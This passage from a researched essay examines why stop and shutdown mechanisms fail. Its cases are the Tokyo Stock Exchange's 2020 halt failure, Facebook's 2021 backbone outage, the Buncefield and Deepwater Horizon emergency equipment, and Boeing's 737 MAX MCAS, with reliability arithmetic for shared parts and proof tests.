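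The directors put most of the responsibility on Fujitsu and thought it unreasonable to expect the exchange to find an error in the manual. But they thought the exchange should have asked for tests using its own settings, given how much depended on the disk. Such tests would have exposed the fault even if no one suspected the manual.

The manual takeover took so long because engineers had also relied on the automatic one when writing their procedures. They had assumed the second unit would take over by itself, so they had no commands ready to force it. From 8:16 they tried cutting power to the first unit, transferring control to the second, and blocking the ports between them. Technicians were preparing to pull out cables in the server room when a command with extra options worked at 9:26.

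### "Never Stop"

Arrowhead replaced a system that had failed seriously in 2005 and 2006, and the exchange ran Arrowhead under the slogan "Never Stop". The directors thought staff had taken the slogan too far. They wrote that even after the disk failed, the exchange treated accepting orders at 8:00 and opening at 9:00 as absolute requirements, which made it harder to reopen later.

They offer little evidence that the slogan had this effect, and their own report contains a more ordinary explanation. During a partial failure in 2012, the exchange had refused orders while trading was halted. Brokers asked it to accept them in future, because otherwise customers' orders build up at the brokers and slow the restart. The exchange then made this its usual policy. Whatever the reason, the exchange had prepared far more thoroughly to keep running than to stop. It had a 30-second target for switching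 disks, but no criteria for reopening the market after a halt and no agreement with brokers on how to handle their orders.

The Tokyo Stock Exchange accepted much of this in its own report on the failure, *10月1日に株式売買システムで発生した障害について* (2020), published on 19 October. It acknowledged that it had prepared several ways to halt trading but none that was sure to work without the disk. It said it would now give resilience, the ability to recover from failures, the same weight as reliability. Its main remedy was a new halt function that does not use the disk, due by the end of November 2020. It had already enabled "On Panic". It also promised to look for other cases in which a halt could fail and to hold regular drills.

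The search for other cases may be more useful than the new halt function, which deals only with the dependency that had already caused trouble. But engineers would have to repeat the search after every upgrade, because an upgrade can put a file that the halt needs back on a shared device, for the same sensible reasons as before.

The exchange also worked on the last step of the stop path, deciding what happens to existing orders and trades after a halt. Under the rules in Japan Exchange Group's *Trading resumption through a system reboot*, a reboot cancels the orders the exchange has received, and brokers in principle resend their customers' orders. Prices restart from that morning's base price. Trades the system processed normally and reported to brokers before the failure remain valid. These rules would have helped in 2020 because brokers would have known beforehand that they needed to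 be able to resend orders.

The 2020 failure also prompted discussion of longer trading hours, because a market that closes later has more chance of reopening on the same day (Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2021). In November 2024 the exchange moved its close from 3:00 to 3:30 p.m. That month it and Fujitsu also launched a fourth version of arrowhead, which recovers faster after a reboot.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

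At Facebook the controls failed after the service had already stopped. No trades or payouts were under way, and the engineers had to reverse a bad command. But like the exchange's staff, they needed to get instructions through to machines.

Facebook's backbone is the private network of fibre-optic cables that joins its data centres. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead took down all its connections. According to the account that Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, published the next day, the company had a tool that audited such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but a bug caused the tool to let this one through.

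A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers translate web names, such as facebook.com, into the numerical addresses computers need to connect. They are in smaller facilities around the world, and each facility advertises to the rest of the internet how to reach its name servers. If a facility's name servers lose contact with the data centres, they withdraw these advertisements, because this suggests the facility has a bad connection.

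That rule makes sense when one facility has a problem, because the others can keep answering queries. When the backbone went down, every facility lost contact, followed the rule and failed closed. The name servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could find them, so Facebook became unreachable.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way because the networks were down. Many of the tools they would normally have used to investigate had also stopped working, because they depended on the name servers. Large companies often keep an out-of-band network, a separate connection to their equipment for when the main one fails. Facebook had one, but it was also down, and Janardhan did not explain why. If it shared a component with the main network, it had the same weakness as Tokyo's emergency halt.

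The company had to send engineers to the data centres, which are hard to get into and contain equipment that is hard to modify even for someone standing next to it. Setting up secure access took extra time. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were on site.

Facebook's engineers then had to restore services carefully. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused more crashes. Facebook had practised restoring services in what it calls storm drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test how the rest of its systems respond. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but engineers had learned from the drills how to bring services back gradually, and they did so without another major failure.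 The Tokyo exchange, by contrast, had its equipment working again at 9:26 but had no rehearsed way of putting it back into use.

### Whether the security was worth the delay

Janardhan acknowledged that measures against intruders had slowed the repair, but he thought much better daily security was worth a slower recovery from what Facebook hoped would be a rare event.

Rough figures make this plausible. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an estimate that Facebook lost about $60 million. If physical security caused half of the outage, and such an outage happens once in ten years, the security costs the company about $3 million a year in slower recovery. That is not much for protecting data centres that hold the messages of billions of people. But the estimate omits what other people lost. A mattress company in Colorado could not reach its audience for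 a day of a week-long sale, and families, schools and businesses in many countries relied on WhatsApp, which Facebook owned.

Janardhan's argument also explains only part of the delay. Locked doors and hardened routers slowed engineers at the data centres, but they had to go there because the remote tools and the out-of-band network had failed. Making internal tools depend on the public name servers has no obvious security benefit. Facebook could have kept its doors just as secure and still given engineers a guarded remote connection that shared nothing with the backbone. After outages in 2025, Cloudflare, which runs network services for other websites, set out to repair its own break-glass access, an emergency way in that bypasses the normal login.

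Two security specialists who spoke to Communications of the ACM were harsher. Johnny Young pointed out that, if Janardhan's account is accurate, an intruder who got into the network could also take it all down with one command. Fred Cohen called the company negligent, arguing that all tools have bugs and no single act should have consequences on this scale. Neither had inside knowledge, and Facebook declined to say more about the audit tool. But Young's point weakens the defence, because Facebook's security evidently did not limit what a single command could do once someone could issue it.

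The trade-off also depends on what the system is doing while people wait to get in. Facebook's services were down, so each hour of delay meant roughly another hour of lost business. If Knight's engineers had needed hours to get in while the router was still trading and losing about $10 million a minute, no plausible gain in security would have made up for the losses. An organisation can accept slow, well-guarded access for restarting a system that has stopped, but it needs much faster access for stopping one that is still acting.

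### The arithmetic of a shared part

Suppose a stop path needs five parts, such as an alarm, a login, a network, a control screen and a disk. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the path works about 99.5 per cent of the time. Many organisations would accept that failure rate of about one attempt in 200.

This calculation assumes that the reason for stopping has nothing to do with the five parts. In Tokyo the reason was the disk. Once the disk has failed, its chance of working is not 99.9 per cent but zero, and the chance that all five parts work is

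0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0 = 0.

The 99.5 per cent is correct as an average over all moments, but people press stop when something has gone wrong, so what matters is how often the path works at those times.

Most faults will not involve the shared part. If one in ten does, the path will always fail for those faults and work 99.5 per cent of the time for the rest, or about 89.6 per cent of the time overall. The table compares two ways of improving this overall rate.

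| Stop path | Fault elsewhere | Fault in the shared part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 99.5% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Every part made ten times more reliable | 99.95% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Shared part replaced by an independent one of the same quality | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Better parts hardly help, because the path still fails whenever the shared part breaks. Tokyo's new halt function is the kind of improvement described in the last row.

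Adding more stop controls does not help if they all depend on the same part. Three independent halts that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail only once in a million attempts. Tokyo's three halts shared a disk, so when it failed, they all failed. A spare for the shared part is better, and Tokyo had one, but the stop still depends on the failover that brings the spare into use. Failover can also go wrong, and Amazon Web Services had to switch off some of its failover automation during an outage in 2025.

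The zero applies only to the route that the engineers designed. When the shared part failed, people lost that quick and orderly route and had to improvise another. In Tokyo they cut off the load balancer, and at Facebook they travelled to the data centres. Both improvised routes worked, but Tokyo lost a day's trading and Facebook's recovery was delayed by several hours.

Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed that all three ways of halting the market depended on the disk. If the exchange's staff had practised them every week with a working disk, every test would have passed. To find the dependency, they would have had to disconnect the disk and then try to halt the market.

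## Buncefield and Deepwater Horizon: emergency shutdown equipment that failed unnoticed

When a pump in a fuel depot breaks, the fuel stops moving and somebody goes to look, but a broken emergency valve has no visible effect until there is an emergency. Latent failures, like the one in Tokyo's spare disk unit, are therefore a particular problem for stop mechanisms, which sit idle nearly all the time. Industrial engineers use periodic tests, called proof tests, to look for hidden faults in safety devices.

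Two major oil industry accidents happened despite regular testing of emergency equipment. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, staff tested a switch meant to stop a tank from overflowing, but the way they finished the test could leave the switch disabled. On the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew tested the well-sealing equipment every week, but not the circuit it would use in an emergency.

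### A gauge, a switch and a lever

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. The main account of the accident is *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for sites with major accident hazards. It draws on findings from more than four years of investigation, many of which became evidence in a criminal trial.

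Tank 912 held up to 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the level and displayed it on a screen in the control room. As the tank filled, the gauge could set off three alarms, which a supervisor had to act on. An independent high-level switch was set above the highest of these alarms. If the petrol reached that height, the switch was meant to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines without a supervisor.

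The switch sat at the top of the tank. When the floating deck on the petrol rose too high, it lifted a weight, the weight raised a magnet, and the magnet tripped an electrical contact that started the shutdown. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, added a test lever so that the switch could be checked without filling the tank to the brim. Raising the lever by hand lifted the magnet and set off the same alarm as a full tank.

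The lever had to be horizontal for normal operation. It could also go down, because customers could install the same switch to detect a tank running empty, and they tested it in that role by lowering the lever. In a high-level switch, the lower position had no use and was dangerous, because it held the magnet down and rising petrol could no longer trip the contact. A padlock kept the lever horizontal, and without it the lever could drop by itself.

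On TAV's earlier model, a notch also held the lever in place, so the padlock was only an extra precaution. On the redesigned model, only the padlock held the lever, but TAV did not make this clear to its customers. As with the disk setting in Tokyo, a familiar part now had a different function.

The contractor Motherwell Control Systems fitted one of these switches to Tank 912 on 1 July 2004 and left off the padlock. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. After each periodic test, the lever was either down or loose enough to fall.

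The next test would not have exposed the problem, because the alarm sounded when the tester raised the lever and the switch appeared to work. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in July 2006, warns of this and adds that sites in Britain and abroad used the same type of switch.

The COMAH Competent Authority blames TAV for not explaining the padlock, Motherwell because its experienced staff should have known better, and the depot's operator for not understanding its own safety equipment. But many other users had also left the padlock off because they thought it was for security, which suggests that the design was a bigger problem than one contractor's carelessness. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

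### The night of 10 December 2005

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 on Saturday. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so none sounded. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof.

The night was windless, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and alerted staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days.

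The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice the stuck gauge before the tank overflowed. At the pipeline's earlier rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol would have entered the tank in that time, almost a quarter of its capacity. With the tank filling this fast, a constant reading should have been easy to spot.

But the control room had only one screen for the gauges, which could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. The supervisors were receiving unleaded petrol from two pipelines and seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. They couldn't see the flow rate in the pipeline feeding Tank 912, because staff elsewhere controlled it. Shortly before the explosion, the rate rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

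Even after noticing the problem, supervisors would still have had to stop the pipeline. The red emergency stop button on the screen should have closed the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. They would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring company's site. The only other emergency stop for that pipeline was a high-level switch.

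### How the alarms became a routine signal

Throughput at the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Much of the increase came after 2002, when the Shell terminal next door closed and the depot took over its business. Supervisors were short of empty tank space and diverted deliveries from one tank to another to prevent overfilling.

The supervisors came to rely on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, a practice known as working to alarms. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarm levels differently, and the written procedures didn't say when, if ever, it was acceptable to fill a tank past one. When space was tight, the level sometimes passed even the gauge's highest alarm. The practice was understandable for busy supervisors, since the alarms usually sounded when they should. But it made a warning of abnormal conditions part of the daily routine, and nobody was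 checking the level independently in case the gauge failed.

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors could usually free it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called Motherwell. Each time, the gauge started working again, but nobody found the cause. The 14 failures were not in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. Motherwell's staff didn't ask why they had to come back so often.

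Some control room staff were worried. They had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them that tanks were getting full, and one supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, up to 84 hours in seven days. The operations manager had offered to resign because of the pressure. Management was only partly responsible for these conditions, because the supervisors themselves resisted hiring another colleague, which would have cost them overtime pay.

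The depot's gauge was unreliable and its high-level switch was disabled, and each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. Managers never looked at the two together. Auditors had checked that safety systems existed but not that they were effective, as in Knight Capital's compliance reviews. Staff had also known by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for three months until the new one arrived. A neighbouring tank was used without a switch for at least nine months.

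### The Deepwater Horizon's deadman system

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from BP's Macondo well to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean. The explosions and fire killed 11 people, and the oil spill lasted for months. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a 400-ton stack of valves and rams about 57 feet tall. Most of its sealing parts were designed to close around the drill pipe. Only the blind shear ram, which had blades, could cut through the pipe and seal the well.

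The crew could close this ram from the rig. If an accident cut the preventer off from the rig, a "deadman" system on the preventer was designed to close the ram automatically. It activated after three losses: electrical power and communications from the rig, communication between the preventer's two control pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. An explosion could cause all three at once.

A loss of signals triggered the deadman system, just as it stops a machine that runs only while it receives permission. But closing the ram took energy, and with the rig cut off, this could come only from batteries and stored hydraulic pressure on the seabed. If the batteries were flat, the ram stayed open, although the name "deadman" suggests that it would close.

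To guard against this, the designers had included two pods, called blue and yellow, with two computers in each. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and the two in a pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves. Any one of the four computers should have been able to close the ram.

### Two wiring faults and a dead battery

Both pods had faulty wiring, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), which analyses tests on the recovered equipment. In the blue pod, the wiring falsely indicated that power and communications from the rig had failed, so the pod connected its 27-volt battery too early, and the battery was flat before the accident.

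In the yellow pod, the fault was in the valve that should have started the ram. It had two magnetic coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open the valve alone. Somebody had connected one coil the wrong way round, so when both had power, their magnetic fields cancelled each other and the valve stayed shut.

But one of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries had also failed. The computer on that battery could not power its coil, so the other coil opened the valve unopposed. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the board, calls the battery failure "serendipitous". With two good batteries, the valve would most likely have stayed shut. Tests of the recovered yellow pod on land support this explanation. In the first, the ram closed only after a delay, apparently because the weak battery had to run down. In two later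 tests, with the battery already dead, the ram closed without delay.

According to the board, the system fired but did not seal the well. A few minutes earlier, the crew had stopped the flow by closing a different ram around the drill pipe. Pressure inside the pipe was then much higher than outside, and the board thinks this buckled the pipe and pushed it off centre. The shear ram's blades missed part of the pipe and punctured it without cutting all the way through. Oil began to flow again, so an attempt to stop the accident had made it worse, as Knight's rollback did.

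Investigators disagree about whether the deadman system fired. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) argues that the ram more likely closed on 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle cut a rod to trigger a separate mechanism. Its main argument is that witnesses saw the fire grow, when even a partly closed ram should have reduced the flow for a while.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had non-public results from a second round of tests and did its own experiments on a valve of the same type. Its account of the electronics therefore rests on more evidence, although it cannot rule out every alternative. Engineering Services also considered whether the weak battery had lasted long enough to power its coil, but thought this improbable, partly because batteries perform worse in the cold of the seabed. In any case, the pods had serious faults before the accident,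 and nobody on the rig knew.

Even a ram that worked perfectly would probably not have saved the 11 people who died, because gas had already risen past the preventer when the rig lost contact with it. The National Academies concluded that sealing the well might have kept the rig from sinking and would probably have limited the spill.

### Weekly tests of a different circuit

BP and Transocean tested the preventer's everyday functions weekly, as the rules required. The shear ram had a low-pressure hydraulic circuit for closing when no pipe was in the way and a high-pressure circuit for cutting pipe. The weekly tests used the low-pressure circuit. The deadman system used the high-pressure circuit, which had its own valve, and in the yellow pod that valve had the crossed wires. The weekly tests therefore couldn't show whether the ram would close in an emergency.

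US rules did not require rigs like the Deepwater Horizon to have or test a deadman system. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested the system before or after lowering the preventer to the Macondo well. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator had warned that crews had no way to verify such a system, and that the first sign of a dead battery would be a failure to operate when needed. The manufacturer, Cameron, offered an option for monitoring battery voltage from the rig, but the Deepwater Horizon did not have it.

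The type of test matters as much as whether one takes place. If a technician had powered the yellow pod's two coils one at a time, the valve would have opened both times and passed. Only a test that powered both together, as the deadman system did, would have shown that the coils cancelled each other. Cameron's and Transocean's written procedures both included this step, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had carried it out on this valve, which workers had probably rebuilt on the rig.

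Redundancy also made faults harder to find. The crew could not test the four computers separately, so a test of the whole system would have passed if any one of them worked. A whole-system test run while the blue pod's battery was still good would have succeeded despite the wiring faults in both pods. After the accident, US rules began to require such tests, but the board warned in 2014 that they could still miss the same faults. Cameron's factory test was better because it checked each computer alone and cut off power and hydraulic pressure in both orders. It would have revealed the blue pod's wiring fault because the pod would have fired too early.

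For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew also used drill pipe 6⅝ inches across, which was too thick for the preventer's shear ram to cut reliably, according to Cameron's own formula. Transocean had a workaround that cut the pipe with a stronger ram first, but the deadman system could not perform it. The shear ram had cut pipe of this size once, in 2003, but crews could hardly repeat the test often because cutting pipe can damage the blades. On the day of the accident, the pipe in the preventer was thinner and within the shear ram's rating.

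### The arithmetic of proof tests

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires operators to run periodic proof tests, following a written procedure designed to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. The tests must cover the entire system, from the sensor to the valve, although different parts can be tested on different schedules. Operators must repair any faults the tests reveal, keep records, and base the interval between tests on a calculation of how often the system may fail when needed. Cloud companies that run emergency drills do something similar, though usually with less calculation.

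The calculation starts with λ, the rate at which hidden failures occur, and T, the time between tests. Assume that λ is constant, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs are immediate. The probability that the device has failed by time t after a test is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt, when λt is small.

This probability is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one. An emergency may come at any time in between, so the average probability of failure is

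(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Take λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about one failure in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 per cent.

With a test only every ten years, the formula gives 8.8 per cent, slightly above the exact average of about 8.3 per cent because the approximation is less accurate over such a long period. Engineers grade safety systems by safety integrity level, and a level 2 system must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies. This device just meets level 2 if it is tested every year, but misses it by a wide margin if it is tested every ten years.

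The assumption that each test finds every fault did not hold on the Deepwater Horizon. Suppose weekly tests detect only half of the possible faults, because the rest are in a circuit that the tests do not use. Over ten years, the untested half alone gives an average failure probability of about 4.3 per cent. Weekly partial tests therefore leave an average failure probability almost five times as high as one complete test a year would.

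Testing redundant parts together can also miss faults. Suppose four independent computers each fail at the rate above, and a yearly test passes if at least one works. After ten years of passed tests, there is about a 50% chance that at least one computer has failed. The real computers were not fully independent, because each pair shared a battery.

The formula also assumes that the device worked to begin with. Somebody probably connected the coil wrongly when rebuilding the valve, so the fault did not become more likely with time, as a random failure would. No value of λ describes such a fault, and only a realistic test after the rebuild could have caught it.

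A test can also bypass the broken part. An overfilled unit exploded at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, nine months before Buncefield. Technicians had tested a high-level alarm by pushing up its float with a metal rod. The alarm sounded, but the float had a defect that probably stopped the liquid from lifting it, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid level, which would also have tested the float.

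### When the test disables the device

At Buncefield, the switch on Tank 912 was most likely to stop working at the end of a test, because that was when the tester let go of the lever. This is a more basic problem for the formula, which assumes that a device is most certain to work when it is tested.

Let p be the probability that a test leaves the device disabled until the next one. The average probability of failure becomes approximately

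p + (1 − p) × λT/2.

The table uses the same λ as before, with the exact average for the ten-year interval.

| Time between tests | Tests never disable the device | 1 test in 20 disables it | Every test disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.07% | 5.1% | 100% |
| One year | 0.9% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Ten years | 8% | 13% | 100% |

If tests never do damage, testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the risk to about a twelfth. If one test in 20 leaves the lever down, more frequent testing hardly helps, because the risk cannot fall below 5 per cent. Buncefield's procedures required monthly tests, which would have put the switch in the top left of the table, but without the padlock it was much closer to the right-hand column.

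The difference is large when the everyday controls are also unreliable. The gauge on Tank 912 was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. Suppose one in 50 of those failures would overfill the tank unless the switch stopped the flow, so the depot needs the switch once a year. The tank would then overflow about once in 110 years with a switch that fails 0.9 per cent of the time, and once a year with a disabled switch.

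To reduce p, somebody has to check the device after the test as well as during it. At Buncefield, a second person could have confirmed in a few seconds, once the alarm had stopped, that the lever was horizontal and locked. That check would have relied on both people knowing what the padlock was for, but TAV's pin works even without that knowledge.

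## The Boeing 737 MAX and Waymo: automation that gained authority

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the switches for shutting off automatic control of the tail worked as designed, unlike the emergency equipment at Buncefield and on the Deepwater Horizon, which had failed before anyone needed it. But the switches also cut power to the motor that pilots needed to regain control. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches, found that they could not control the aircraft without the motor, and turned the power back on. The software they had tried to stop then moved the tail again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

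Boeing had increased that software's authority during development and removed some of the pilots' ways of stopping it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has also given its automation more authority, by reducing how often its cars wait for a person to confirm a decision. Both are cases of autonomy creep, but the companies had very different grounds for the change.

### Trimming an airliner

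An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser, with hinged surfaces called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. Holding the column against a steady force is tiring, so pilots also trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser until the nose stays at the angle they want without force on the column.

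The 737 MAX's stabiliser can tilt through about 17 degrees, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, on the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes. A single electric motor moves the stabiliser. Pilots control the motor with thumb switches on the control wheel, and the automatic systems control it too. If the motor has no power, pilots can move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside their seats.

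The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes its origins. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. In 2011 Boeing was under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. These had to sit further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Their thrust could now push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one mandatory test manoeuvre, the control column also went slack as pilots pulled it, although the rules require a smooth feel.

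Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, but they proved unsatisfactory. It then turned to software called MCAS, which would tilt the stabiliser to bring the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS could act only at high speed, in conditions that airline passengers would hardly ever meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

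Boeing's redesign increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. When the stabiliser is in line with the aircraft's body, it is 4.2 degrees from its nose-down limit. If nobody countered it, MCAS would reach that limit from there in two full activations instead of seven. Larger actions leave people less time to respond, as did the number of actions per second that created the danger at Knight Capital.

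MCAS was originally designed to act only when both the G-force and the angle of attack were high. According to KNKT, the version that airlines received acted when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a faulty sensor could activate it in level flight.

Some Boeing staff had noticed the problem. In December 2015 an employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, a colleague answered a similar question by wrongly saying that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. That month an engineer also asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the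 plane badly out of trim. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing relied on pilots to stop a faulty activation of MCAS. In a simulator in November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react. The result was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing's internal records from July 2015 onwards included this finding and put pilots' typical reaction time at about 4 seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in six updates of its internal document but never gave it to the FAA. One slow test does not show how many airline pilots would be as slow, but most of them, unlike the test pilot, had never heard of MCAS.

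The pilots had not heard of MCAS because Boeing left it out of their manual. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of MCAS from the manual and training materials. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and House staff could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Minutes from 2013 record a worry that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly, by name, and described it as new. Its chief executive at the time said the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail about its systems.

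### What the pilots lost

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic systems from trimming the nose down. This was a good stop control because pilots pull back anyway when the nose drops, without having to diagnose the problem first. Boeing had to modify this cut-out for the MAX because it would have blocked MCAS, which was meant to act while a pilot was pulling the nose too high. According to HeraldNet, pilots said Boeing had not told them of the change before the first crash.

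Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that kept this safeguard. On the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker, pilots could stop MCAS by pulling back. The tanker's version also used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. A version this mild may not have given the MAX the handling that the rules required.

*Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) used flight manuals to show that Boeing also changed the cut-out switches between the pilots' seats. On the previous model, the 737 NG, the left switch could disable the thumb switches and the right one could disable only the automatic trim. On the MAX, either switch cut all power to the motor.

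| Pilot's action | 737 NG | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the column | Stops automatic nose-down trim | Does not stop MCAS |
| Press the thumb switches | Overrides automatic trim | Overrides MCAS, which can start again after release |
| Use the right-hand cut-out switch alone | Stops automatic trim but leaves the thumb switches working | Stops all electric trim |
| Use both cut-out switches | Stops all electric trim | Stops all electric trim |

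An FAA list of differences between the two models mentioned only that the switches had new labels.

Boeing also intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software displayed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which about 20 per cent had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It judged that the mistake did not affect safety because the warning called for no action from the crew. The written procedure did not require any, but a crew who saw the warning might have suspected a faulty sensor sooner.

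### The same fault on two consecutive flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a newly replaced sensor took off from Denpasar for Jakarta with 182 passengers. A stall warning began shaking the captain's column almost immediately and continued for 96 minutes. The captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were reliable. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain had never heard of MCAS, but he noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and flipped the cut-out switches about eight minutes after departure.

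A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit also helped by noticing that the aircraft was diving while the captain was reaching for a handbook.

After landing, the crew put the switches back to normal. The captain reported several instrument faults to the engineer but did not mention that he had needed to cut the power. He also filed a safety report that described the trim system running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

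The second crew had the same switches but did not use them. According to The Seattle Times, MCAS pushed the nose down more than two dozen times in seven minutes, while the crew countered it with their thumb switches and by pulling on the column. Each time they succeeded, the symptom went away for a few seconds. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, but in a classic runaway the stabiliser keeps moving in one direction and does not pause whenever the pilot intervenes.

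### Why the Ethiopian crew restored the power

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to deal with MCAS with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which was to flip the cut-out switches and then trim by hand with the wheel.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the plane's left sensor gave an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees while the right one gave 15.3. The crew countered MCAS with their thumb switches and then used the cut-out switches. The flight recorder data show that the cut-out switches stopped MCAS, because there were four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser. One command presumably came while the power was off.

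But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, pushing the nose down. The pilots now had to turn the trim wheel by hand but could not move it, probably because the air was pressing too hard on the tail. Such forces grow with the square of speed, so flying 40 per cent faster roughly doubles them. The US National Transportation Safety Board said the aircraft was flying too fast partly because the crew had not reduced thrust (reported in AIN, 2022).

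Only the electric motor could still move the stabiliser, and the crew appear to have restored its power. This also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again, because the MAX had no switch that disabled MCAS but left the motor powered. MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Like the workshop isolator that disconnects a machine's motor and its electric brake together, the cut-out stopped the harmful action but also removed the means of dealing with its effects. The Lion Air captain could tolerate this because his crew could still trim by hand. The Ethiopian crew had to hold a heavy column with no way to relieve the force, so they reversed the cut-out. A stop control can pass every ground test and still be unusable in flight, because this problem appears only when the aircraft is already badly out of trim.

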